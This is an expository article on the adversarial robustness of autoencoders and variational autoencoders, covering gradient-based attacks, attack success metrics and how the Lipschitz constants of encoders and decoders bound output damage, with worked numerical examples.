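# Adversarial robustness of autoencoders and the Lipschitz constants of their encoders and decoders

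## Autoencoders, small input changes and the mathematics needed

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers use autoencoders to compress images, remove noise, flag unusual data and generate pictures. An autoencoder's adversarial robustness is how little its output changes when someone makes a small change to the input, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Researchers first studied such changes on classifiers, which are networks that output a label. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) then extended this work to autoencoders. Much of the theory since then concerns Lipschitz constants, numbers that cap how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

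### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction loss

Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so a computer can store it as a list x of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The encoder E maps x to a much shorter list, the latent. Tabacof and colleagues used 20 latent numbers for MNIST. The decoder D maps these 20 numbers back to 784, which form a new picture. The whole autoencoder is Y(x) = D(E(x)). The encoder and decoder are both neural networks, which are chains of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights) and then applies a simple non-linear function.

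*Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) defines the training task, which sets the weights, as finding the encoder and decoder that minimise the average reconstruction loss over the data. The loss is usually the L2 distance between input and output, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. If each of the digit's 784 pixels is off by 0.1 in the reconstruction, the squares add up to 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 and the distance is 2.8. This distance between an input and its reconstruction, ‖x − Y(x)‖, is the reconstruction error.

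If the latent also had 784 numbers, the network could copy its input with zero error. With only 20 numbers, it cannot copy arbitrary pictures, so to reach a low error it must encode what varies from digit to digit, such as slant and stroke thickness. Bank and colleagues note that when the encoder and decoder are both linear, the autoencoder learns the same latent representation as principal component analysis, which finds the flat low-dimensional surface nearest to the data. With non-linear layers, the autoencoder can fit a curved surface instead.

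### Variational autoencoders

A plain autoencoder sends each picture to a single point. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, outputs a probability distribution over latents. For each latent coordinate it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model then draws a latent

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε,  with ε ~ N(0, I).

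Here ε is fresh random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Writing the draw in this form makes it possible to compute the derivatives of the loss with respect to μ and σ, which training requires. With ε held fixed, μ + σ ⊙ ε is differentiable in both μ and σ, unlike a bare random draw.

For normal distributions, Bank and colleagues write the training loss as

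loss(x) = c‖x − D(z)‖² + KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where the constant c sets the weight of the first term. That term is the reconstruction loss again. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. In the VAE it compares the encoder's distribution for x with the prior, a fixed standard normal distribution that does not depend on x. For one latent coordinate, the closed form that Kingma and Welling derive comes to

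½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

With μ = 0 and σ = 1 this is zero. It rises to 2.0 if the mean moves to μ = 2, and to about 1.8 if the mean stays at 0 but the spread narrows to σ = 0.1. The KL term therefore pulls every picture's distribution towards the same broad distribution around the origin. Training a VAE balances this pull against the reconstruction term, which favours narrow, well-separated distributions because they let the decoder tell the pictures apart.

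The two-term loss comes from treating a VAE as a probabilistic model of the data, which draws z from the prior and then decodes it. Ideally, training would maximise the probability that this model assigns to each x, but that requires an integral over all possible latents, which is intractable for a deep network. Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives a computable lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, and minimising the loss raises this bound. The gap between the bound and the true log-probability is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact distribution of latents given x.

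Because a VAE draws z at random, the same picture gives a slightly different reconstruction on every pass, and measurements of an attack have to account for this. Tabacof and colleagues sampled each data point 100 times and reported the average. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) follows the usual convention of taking the mean of the decoder's output distribution as the reconstruction, which leaves the draw of z as the only source of randomness.

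### The main model families

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a factor β. A larger β makes the latent coordinates less correlated but the reconstruction somewhat worse; in the loss above, doubling β has the same effect as halving c. The TC-VAE, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), splits the KL term into three parts and penalizes one of them more heavily. This part is the total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent coordinates depend on one another across the whole dataset. Both models are meant to produce a disentangled latent, in which each coordinate tracks a separate property of the picture.

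NVAE (Vahdat and Kautz, 2020) divides its latent variables into ordered groups, each conditioned on the groups before it, so that the first groups carry the global structure of an image and the later ones its fine detail. Vahdat and Kautz believed it was the first VAE to work on natural images as large as 256 by 256 pixels.

A diffusion autoencoder uses a diffusion model as its decoder, a network that turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. In *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021), the latent has two parts. A learned encoder produces a vector of 512 numbers that holds the overall content, and a noise map holds the remaining detail. The noise map has as many numbers as the image, so only the vector is a bottleneck.

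He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, train a masked autoencoder by cutting an image into patches, hiding a large random share of them (75 per cent, for example) and having the network reconstruct the missing pixels. The encoder receives only the visible patches. The training loss is computed only on the hidden ones (*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, 2025). Discrete-latent models such as VQ-VAE restrict the latent to a finite set of codes, so it can only jump from one code to another. This makes gradient-based attacks harder to apply, and much of the work on attacking autoencoders does not cover these models.

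### Perturbations, budgets and gradient ascent

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input x, chosen to spoil the output. Each pixel of the attacked input x + δ must stay in the valid range from black to white. The output damage is ‖Y(x + δ) − Y(x)‖, the distance between the outputs for the attacked and clean inputs.

Without a limit on δ the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could swap in a different picture. The limit is the perturbation budget c (a separate quantity from the weight c in the VAE loss), the largest size that δ may have in a stated norm. Two norms are common:

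- The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.
- The L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Two perturbations can have almost the same L2 norm but very different L∞ norms. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.05 gives an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. Turning two black pixels white gives an L2 norm of 1.41 but an L∞ norm of 1, twenty times as large. The L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and changing each by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of about 22. A perturbation budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the image size and the scale of the pixel values.

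Most of the attacks in this literature assume white-box access: the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, and can compute derivatives through it. The weights stay fixed throughout and only the input changes. The attacker then looks for the δ within the budget that maximises the output damage, and the standard tool is gradient ascent with projection. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the damage with respect to each entry of δ, and it points in the direction in which the damage rises fastest. The procedure runs as follows:

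1. Fill δ with tiny random values.
2. Run x + δ through the autoencoder, measure the output damage and compute its gradient.
3. Move δ a small step along the gradient.
4. If δ has left the budget, project it back to the nearest point inside, then return to step 2.

For an L∞ budget, projection means clipping each entry separately. With c = 0.05, an entry that a step has pushed to 0.07 goes back to 0.05. For an L2 budget, projection means shrinking all of δ by the factor c/‖δ‖₂. The random start matters because the damage is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0. The gradient of the squared damage is also zero there, so an attack that started at the clean input would never move. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) also start from small random noise, and they take their steps with Adam, a common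 optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum or progress slowly where the gradient is small, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst damage the budget allows. An attack may fail because the autoencoder is robust or only because the search was poor.

### The Jacobian and its singular values

How a network responds to small changes near one input depends on its Jacobian, the matrix J of all derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For small δ,

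Y(x + δ) ≈ Y(x) + Jδ,

and for a smooth network the error of this first-order approximation shrinks with the square of δ, so halving the perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a network has two inputs and two outputs, and that at some input its Jacobian is

J = [ 1.55  1.45 ]
  [ 1.45  1.55 ].

Raising both inputs by 0.1 changes each output by 0.1 × (1.55 + 1.45) = 0.30, three times the change in each input. Raising the first input by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the outputs by +0.01 and −0.01, a tenth of the change in each input. Both perturbations have an L2 norm of 0.141, but the first changes the outputs thirty times as much as the second.

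The stretching factors, 3 and 0.1, are the singular values of J. Every matrix maps a circle of perturbations of radius 1 to an ellipse (in more dimensions, a sphere to an ellipsoid), and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. J cannot stretch any perturbation by more than its largest singular value, so to first order the worst damage under an L2 budget c is c times that value. A Lipschitz constant of the network, measured in the L2 norm, is an upper bound on the largest singular value at every input. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, here 30, is the condition number.

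The same example shows why gradient ascent finds the harmful direction. The gradient of half the squared damage is JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The squared singular values are 9 and 0.01, so each step of size η multiplies the part of δ along the stretched direction by 1 + 9η and the part along the shrunk direction by 1 + 0.01η. If the two parts start equal and η = 0.1, the stretched part is about 600 times as large as the other after ten steps.

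By the chain rule, an autoencoder's Jacobian is the decoder's Jacobian at the latent times the encoder's Jacobian at the input. With 784 pixels and 20 latent numbers, this product is a 784 by 784 matrix with at most 20 nonzero singular values. To first order, changes in the other 764 or more directions do not affect the output. Random noise spreads evenly over all 784 directions, so on average at most 20/784 of its squared length, about 2.6 per cent, lies in directions that affect the output. An optimised perturbation can lie entirely in those directions. Low damage under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

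Computing the largest stretching factor of a deep network over all inputs is generally infeasible, so designers often control each layer separately. Vahdat and Kautz added the largest singular value of each layer to NVAE's training loss. They did this to stabilize training, because a jump in the encoder's output after a slight change in its input would make the KL term grow very large.

### Where reconstruction models are used

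The harm from a wrong reconstruction depends on who relies on it. In compression, the recipient has only the decoded file. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) gives the hypothetical case of a contract that looks innocent to the sender but decodes into a different contract for the recipient. Anomaly detectors learn from normal examples alone and commonly treat a high reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly, so a perturbation that lowers the error can hide a fault or an intrusion, and one that raises it can set off a false alarm. In denoising, later viewers see the output instead of the original and may mistake damage for real detail. Some image editors encode a photograph, alter its latent and decode the result, as Preechakul and colleagues do to change attributes of a face, and an error in the latent carries over into the edited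 picture. Other systems drop the decoder after training and feed the latent to a classifier. A corrupted latent can then lead to a wrong label, and there is no reconstruction in which someone might notice the problem.

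## What counts as a successful attack, and why classifiers were studied first

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, so robustness at a given input can be measured by the size of the smallest perturbation that does so. Autoencoders have no equivalent test of success because their outputs are continuous pixel values. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues note in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2022) that almost any change to a VAE's input changes its reconstruction a little. Researchers therefore have to decide which change to measure and how large it must be for an attack to count as successful.

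### Three distances that can disagree

Researchers score attacks by the output damage, the reconstruction error of the attacked input x + δ, or the distance to the target, ‖Y(x + δ) − t‖, where t is a picture the attacker chose.

These distances can lead to different conclusions about whether an attack succeeded, even for a two-pixel image. Suppose the clean input is (1, 0) and the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly, as (0.4, 0). The attacker raises the second pixel by 0.1, and the autoencoder now returns (1, 0.1), a perfect copy of the attacked input. The output damage is 0.61, about six times the size of the perturbation. The reconstruction error has fallen from 0.6 to zero, so an anomaly detector that relies on it would classify the input as normal. If the attacker's target was (0, 1), the attack failed, because the output's distance to the target rose from 1.08 to 1.35.

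The triangle inequality limits how far damage and error can diverge:

output damage ≤ attacked reconstruction error + ‖δ‖ + clean reconstruction error.

In the example, the inequality is 0.61 ≤ 0 + 0.1 + 0.6. If the clean error had been only 0.05, the same damage would have required an attacked error of at least 0.46. For an accurate autoencoder, a small perturbation that does great damage therefore also raises the reconstruction error. A damaging perturbation can lower the reconstruction error when the clean reconstruction was already poor, as it often is for the unusual inputs that an anomaly detector has to catch.

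The wording in the literature is loose. Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2025), in *ALMA*, describe their attack as maximising the reconstruction error, but their formula measures the output damage. Papers also define the target differently. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues measured the distance to the target image, while Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, aimed for the autoencoder's reconstruction of the target, which is the closest match the model can reasonably be expected to produce.

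L2 distance also doesn't measure what a picture depicts. An even blend of a 3 and an 8 is halfway from the 3 to the 8, though nobody would read it as an 8. Tabacof and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they directly minimised the distance between output and target, which only blurred the reconstruction. Barrett and colleagues keep the L2 distance because earlier theory used it and because it corresponds to the log-probability under a Gaussian, a common choice for a VAE's output distribution.

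### The experiment of 2016

Tabacof and colleagues wanted to do more than spoil a reconstruction. They tried to make the autoencoder rebuild a completely different, valid picture. Since the decoder receives only the latent, they attacked the latent, searching for the perturbation δ that minimises

Δ(E(x + δ), E(t)) + C‖δ‖

while every pixel stays within its valid range. The first term measures how far the attacked image's latent lies from the target's latent. For plain autoencoders Δ was the L2 distance. For VAEs it was the KL divergence, which worked better. The constant C sets the price of distortion: a large C keeps δ close to zero, and a C near zero lets the attack pursue the target at almost any cost.

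An attacker can search for the value of C at which a classifier's label just flips, but a reconstruction has no such point, so Tabacof and colleagues tested a wide range of values. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target images and attacked each pair with 100 values of C, spaced logarithmically from 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) to 2²⁰ (about a million). They attacked both a VAE and a deterministic autoencoder on MNIST, with every pixel set to black or white, and on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. The MNIST models had fully connected layers. The SVHN models had convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, and 100 latent numbers.

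Each attack is one point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the L2 norm of the distortion divided by the distance between original and target, so at 1 the attacker could have submitted the target instead. The vertical axis shows the distance from output to target, rescaled to be 1 when the output is no closer to the target than the clean reconstruction was, and 0 when it is as close as the autoencoder's reconstruction of the target.

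Distortions of the size that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. With more distortion, the points followed a nearly straight line, so each gain for the attacker required a proportional increase in distortion. The line ended at a "hinge", where the latent already matched the target's and more distortion didn't help the attacker. The hinge came well before 1, and Tabacof and colleagues used its position as a measure of resistance. By this measure, VAEs were slightly more resistant than deterministic autoencoders, and MNIST models were much more resistant than SVHN models. Tabacof and colleagues also tuned C by hand and found some cases in which the attacked image still resembled the original while the output approached the target.

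Researchers had hoped to see a sudden drop at some level of distortion. A network that behaves almost linearly over the range would instead produce a straight line. Both fragile and robust models can produce such a line, and they differ in how steep it is.

For comparison, Tabacof and colleagues ran the same procedure on classifiers for the two datasets, with C between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2²⁰, and recorded the probability of the wrong class the attacker wanted. Here the change was sudden, with the probability staying low and then jumping. They then converted each probability p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the step that turns the last layer's raw outputs into probabilities. The relation was nearly linear again on this scale. Logits of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so a steady change in the logit looks like a jump in the probability.

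Tabacof and colleagues concluded that this conversion to probabilities helps the attacker. The conversion explains the shape of the curve, but not why so little distortion changes the label. It preserves the order of the classes, so the label changes at the same distortion with or without it. A more likely explanation is that an attack on a classifier only has to raise one output above another, whereas this attack on autoencoders had to replace a whole picture.

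### From a curve to a single number

Tabacof and colleagues had compared these graphs by eye, which allows only a rough ranking. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues named them distortion–distortion plots and, to compare them more precisely, introduced the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC). They attack a pair of images with 51 values of C, including zero, join the resulting points with straight lines and compute the area underneath. The area is near 1 if the output stayed far from the target throughout, and near 0 if the attack reached the target with almost no distortion.

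The AUDDC is 0.25 when the curve falls in a straight line from the top left corner to a hinge at distortion 0.5. If an autoencoder copied every input perfectly, an attacker could fade the original into the target, which would trace the diagonal and give 0.5. A score far above 0.5 is therefore a reason to suspect that the attack was weak, as well as evidence that the model is robust. The score depends on both the model and the attack. For example, DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its picture in steps, averaged 0.95 under an attack on its latent and 0.47 under an attack on its output.

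The area also doesn't show at which distortions the damage occurs. Suppose a second model's curve falls to 0.45 at a distortion of 0.05, then declines in a straight line to zero at 1. Its area is 0.25, the same as for the line with its hinge at 0.5. But at a distortion of 0.05, the attacker has covered 55 per cent of the way to the target on the second model and 10 per cent on the first. An attacker who must avoid notice is limited to small distortions, so only the left edge of the plot matters in that case.

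Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tried other summaries, such as the slope of a fitted line, but preferred the area because it agreed better with their impression of the pictures. *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (2020) adopted the AUDDC. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) uses a different area score, based on LPIPS and SSIM. These two measures of image similarity are designed to match human perception more closely than a pixel-by-pixel distance does.

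Kos and colleagues instead used a classifier to measure success. They trained it on the latents, fed each attacked reconstruction back through the encoder, and classified the resulting latent. They then counted how often the predicted class differed from the true one and how often it matched the attacker's target. This gives a clear success rate, but it requires labelled data. It also measures only whether the output belongs to the target's class, so if the target is a zero, any zero counts, whatever its slant or thickness.

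### Robustness as a probability

All of these scores describe what a particular attack achieved. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, looked for a property of the model itself. They fix a tolerance r for the change in the output and consider how likely the model is to stay within it. In the notation of Barrett and colleagues, a model f is (r, ε)-robust to a perturbation δ at an input x if

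P[ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ r ] > ε.

The probability is over the encoder's random draws, and ε is now a threshold between 0 and 1, unrelated to the noise in the VAE formula. Camuto and colleagues originally set it at 0.5, which requires the change to be more likely than not to stay within r. If the change stays within r = 3 with probability 0.93, the model is (3, 0.9)-robust to that perturbation but not (3, 0.95)-robust. In a deterministic autoencoder the probability can only be 0 or 1, so the condition reduces to an output damage of at most r.

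The (r, ε)-robustness margin at x is a value R such that the model is (r, ε)-robust to every perturbation with an L2 norm below R. It is the counterpart of the distance from a classifier's input to the nearest point where the label changes. Camuto and colleagues suggest averaging the margin over the data to get one number for the whole model.

Sampling noise complicates this definition, because a model has no margin if two reconstructions of the same clean input differ by more than r too often. In their analysis, Camuto and colleagues measure change relative to the image decoded from the encoder's mean μ. They also assume that a perturbation shifts only μ, not the spread σ. They tested this assumption by attacking 25 images per model on three datasets, letting the perturbation act on μ, σ or both, and found that most of the damage came through μ.

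The choice of r remains open and, like a perturbation budget, depends on the image size. On an MNIST digit, r = 3 allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.11 per pixel, which is easy to see. On a 256 by 256 colour image, it allows about 0.007, which is invisible if spread evenly.

An attack can only give an upper bound on the margin. If a perturbation of norm 2 moves the output by more than r on most draws, the margin at ε = 0.5 is at most 2. A lower bound requires a proof, such as the one Barrett and colleagues give for VAEs with constrained Lipschitz constants.

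### Why the literature is smaller

In 2016 Tabacof and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to attack autoencoders, and Kos and colleagues, working at the same time, knew of none to attack generative models. In 2018 Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues still called the literature "extremely scarce". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, has 29 sections on attack methods, of which one concerns VAEs and describes only the work of Kos and colleagues. The review sets out to cover only classification, which partly explains the count. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a systematic review with a wider scope, cites 15 papers on adversarial examples in its discussion of autoencoders. In 2025 Ramanaik and colleagues described the robustness of autoencoders as "relatively underexplored" compared with that of classifiers.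 Authors have an incentive to present their subject as neglected, but the reviews also suggest that autoencoders have received less attention.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that attacks on autoencoders are hard both to assess and to perform. They are indeed hard to assess, since the 2023 review lists AUDDC, L2 thresholds and success rates among the measures in use, and results on these different scales are hard to compare. But researchers can run an attack without an agreed criterion. Gradient ascent on the output damage requires only a distance, and Kos and colleagues had a working success rate early on. The lack of an agreed criterion can explain why results did not produce a common ranking of models, but it explains less well why so few people tried to attack autoencoders.

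Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues point to output size as one difficulty in attacking autoencoders, since the attacker must influence thousands of pixel values, while an attack on a classifier often targets only one or two numbers. Attacks have nonetheless succeeded on other networks with large outputs. Wiyatno and colleagues describe Dense Adversary Generation, which attacks networks that label every pixel of an image, and Houdini, which attacks systems for speech recognition and for locating body joints. Unlike autoencoders, many of these systems have discrete labels that an attack can flip, which removes one difficulty. But an autoencoder's bottleneck makes the attacker's task smaller than the pixel count suggests, because matching 20 latent numbers is enough to determine a whole MNIST digit. Attacking through the decoder also adds only modest computation. In tests by Kos and colleagues on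 MNIST, 1,000 such attacks took 734 seconds, compared with 236 seconds for attacks on the latent alone.

Ramanaik and colleagues add that many attack strategies for classifiers are hard to adapt because autoencoders do not predict classes. They give the example of a remedy for weak gradients in quantized networks, whose weights can take only a few values. The remedy needs logits and class predictions, which autoencoders lack. This obstacle is narrow because basic gradient attacks work with any differentiable loss, so the field did not depend on methods built around classes. Kos and colleagues attached a classifier to the encoder so that they could reuse existing attacks unchanged. That attack was the weakest of the three they tried, and they found no effective setting for it on SVHN, so class-based methods may transfer badly to autoencoders.

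Early results may also have discouraged further work. According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, autoencoders are "much more robust to the attack than classifiers", and a reader could easily have concluded that the problem was minor. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Kos and colleagues were reporting successful attacks at about the same time. They also raise the matter of motive, since before their work someone still had to describe a plausible situation in which an attacker would gain from a wrong reconstruction. Their example was image compression, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues likewise expected more attention once autoencoders were used to transmit and store data.

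### Are autoencoders more robust than classifiers?

The 2016 claim is based on comparing two attacks, one of which was harder than the other. The attack on the classifier succeeded once the chosen wrong label scored higher than the original one, while the attack on the autoencoder had to produce a specific picture chosen at random from the dataset. A larger distortion in the autoencoder attack does not show that the autoencoder is less sensitive to its input, because that attack also required a much larger change in the output.

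Kos and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like comparison by attacking a classifier and a decoder that shared an encoder. The autoencoder was a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a second network that judges whether its pictures look real. The classifier was 98 per cent accurate on clean MNIST digits. Under attack, its accuracy fell to zero, and it always predicted the digit the attacker wanted. But many of the reconstructions did not turn into the target digit. Kos and colleagues inferred that the classifier is easier to fool than the generative model.

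The autoencoder looked resistant to that attack, but the attack had optimised the classifier's prediction without using the decoder in its search. A latent attack, which instead moved the latent towards the average latent of the zeros, turned almost every reconstruction into a zero. Its average perturbation was also smaller, with an L2 norm of 2.96 against 3.36 for the first attack.

Direct attacks on the output have had equally uneven results. They failed for Tabacof and colleagues. Kos and colleagues, who believed their version was similar, found that it matched the latent attack on MNIST and surpassed it on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. On SVHN, it produced about 5 convincing zeros in 100 attempts, compared with about 85 for the latent attack. A researcher who tried only the output attack on SVHN would have concluded that the model was robust.

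The successful attacks visibly changed the images. A norm of 2.96 on MNIST is a root-mean-square change of about a tenth of the range from black to white. Random noise of the same size did not significantly change the reconstructions, so the effect came from the direction of the perturbation. On SVHN, 2 of 12 sample images looked like zeros after the attack, and 2 more could pass for either the original digit or a zero. In such cases the attack had partly redrawn the input, and a zero was the correct reconstruction.

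Research on classifiers gives further reason not to treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that a better attack broke defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year. Several defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 failed soon afterwards, because they had only hidden useful gradients from the attacker. Barrett and colleagues expect that VAE defences without a proof of robustness could fail in the same way.

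The results up to 2018 support only the claim that, with the attacks then available, turning one small picture into another chosen picture took a more visible perturbation than changing a classifier's label. They do not establish how much damage an attacker can do without aiming for a particular output. Neither Tabacof and colleagues nor Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tried such an untargeted attack. Kos and colleagues tried one on the latent, but without a fixed perturbation budget, and it normally failed because the distance they were maximising could grow without limit. Ramanaik and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent robustness comes from layers that weaken the gradient as it passes back to the input, which would stop an attack early even where a harmful perturbation exists.

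## How the Lipschitz constants of encoder and decoder bound the damage

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Lipschitz constants help to close this gap, because they limit the damage from every perturbation of a given size, including those nobody has found. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v. If the inequality has to hold only within some region, such as a small ball around one image, L is a local constant. Otherwise it is global. The function tanh has a global constant of 1 because its slope never exceeds 1. The function eˣ has no global constant, since its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from 0 to 1 it has a local constant of about 2.72. The norms below are L2 norms unless another is named.

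### The composition bound

Let L_E be the Lipschitz constant of the encoder and L_D that of the decoder. Then

‖Y(x + δ) − Y(x)‖ = ‖D(E(x + δ)) − D(E(x))‖

  ≤ L_D · ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

  ≤ L_D · L_E · ‖δ‖.

The first line is the autoencoder written as its encoder followed by its decoder. The second follows from the definition of L_D applied to the two latents, and the third from the definition of L_E applied to the two images. With L_E = 2 and L_D = 3, a perturbation of norm 0.1 moves the latent by at most 0.2 and the output by at most 0.6. The inequality also gives a certificate that a perturbation must have norm at least r/(L_D · L_E) to move the output by r.

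If the attacker can move the input x by at most c, local Lipschitz constants are enough. The encoder's constant L_E only has to hold within distance c of x. The attacked latent then stays within L_E · c of E(x), so the decoder's constant only has to hold in that region. These local constants are never larger than the global ones and can be much smaller.

### Local constants and the Jacobian

The local constant depends on the Jacobian J. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, each small step changes the output by the Jacobian at that point times the step. Adding up the steps gives

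Y(x + δ) − Y(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) δ dt.

At each point on the line between two inputs, the Jacobian stretches a small step by at most its largest singular value. The local Lipschitz constant on a ball is therefore the maximum of this singular value over the ball, and the global constant is its maximum over all inputs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) point out in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that this also holds for Lipschitz functions with kinks. These include ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, x) and whose Jacobian exists at almost every input.

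For a very small budget c, only the Jacobian J at x matters. The worst perturbation is then c · v, where v is the unit vector that J stretches most. This vector is the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value, and also the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (Khan and Storkey, 2022) used this eigenvector to attack VAEs. In its examples from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, a step along the eigenvector barely altered the image but changed the reconstruction significantly. To account for the encoder's sampling noise, the paper replaces JᵀJ with its average over that noise, J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ, where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the encoder's mean and standard deviation.

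That matrix describes only the encoder, so its leading eigenvector is the input direction that moves the latent most. An attacker who wants to move the output most needs the leading eigenvector of J_EᵀJ_DᵀJ_DJ_E, where J_E and J_D are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. The decoder can amplify some latent directions more than others, so the two input directions can differ, and the product L_D · L_E can be far above the autoencoder's true Lipschitz constant.

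### Two autoencoders with the same constants

Take three inputs, two latent numbers and the linear encoder

E(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (3x₁, 0.1x₂).

Its constant is 3, the larger of its two stretching factors. Combine it with either of two decoders:

D_A(z₁, z₂) = (z₁/3, 10z₂, 0)

D_B(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂/3, 0).

Each decoder has a constant of 10, so the composition bound is 30 in both cases. The complete autoencoders are

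Y_A(x) = (x₁, x₂, 0)

Y_B(x) = (30x₁, x₂/30, 0).

Autoencoder A copies the first two inputs and drops the third, so as a whole it is a projection with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Autoencoder B as a whole has a Lipschitz constant of 30. For a perturbation of norm 0.1, multiplying the encoder and decoder constants gives a damage bound of 3 for both autoencoders, but the true worst damage is 0.1 for A and 3 for B.

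The difference comes from alignment. The encoder stretches x₁ and maps it onto z₁. Decoder D_B stretches z₁ most, so the factors 3 and 10 multiply, whereas D_A stretches z₂ most, so no perturbation is stretched by both factors. For any linear autoencoder, let θ be the angle between the latent direction onto which the encoder maps the input direction it stretches most and the latent direction that the decoder stretches most. The Lipschitz constant of the whole autoencoder then lies between L_D · L_E · |cos θ| and L_D · L_E. Two random directions in a 20-dimensional latent space typically have a cosine of about 0.22 in absolute value, so the product L_D · L_E can easily be several times higher than the actual constant.

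The Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder set an upper limit on the damage but don't determine it, although Ramanaik and colleagues write that an autoencoder's robustness "is characterized by the Lipschitz bounds of its components". Autoencoders A and B have the same component constants, but B's worst damage is 30 times A's.

B is useless as an autoencoder because it returns 30x₁ instead of x₁. Training on the reconstruction loss pushes the decoder to undo what the encoder did, so the decoder tends to stretch weakly where the encoder stretches strongly, as in A. This is a reason to expect the product to overstate the damage for accurate autoencoders. But training only controls the response to variation that occurs in the data, so a low reconstruction error on normal data is no evidence of a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose x₃ is zero in every training image, the encoder outputs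 (x₁, x₂ + 50x₃) and the decoder outputs (z₁, z₂, 0). The autoencoder reconstructs every training image perfectly, yet raising x₃ by 0.1 moves the output by 5.

### Rescaling the latent

The constants of the encoder and decoder also depend on the units of the latent. Multiply the encoder's output by a positive number s, and divide the decoder's input by s before decoding:

E_s(x) = s · E(x)

D_s(z) = D(z/s).

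The two changes cancel, so D_s(E_s(x)) = D(E(x)) for every x. The encoder's constant becomes s · L_E and the decoder's becomes L_D/s. With s = 0.01, the constant of the encoder above falls from 3 to 0.03 and the decoder's rises from 10 to 1,000, but the autoencoder responds to every attack exactly as before. A small encoder constant or a large decoder constant therefore doesn't by itself show how robust the autoencoder is.

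The product stays the same under this change because s cancels, but it can change when the latent coordinates are scaled by different factors. If the encoder of A divides z₁ by 3 and multiplies z₂ by 10, it outputs (x₁, x₂), and the matching decoder outputs (z₁, z₂, 0). Both constants are now 1, so the bound has fallen from 30 to 1 for the same autoencoder. For B, no change of coordinates can bring the product below 30, because the bound holds in any coordinates and B stretches some perturbations by a factor of 30. The proof in *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) uses the same cancellation for non-linear maps. Putting a map after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder leaves the output and the reconstruction loss unchanged.

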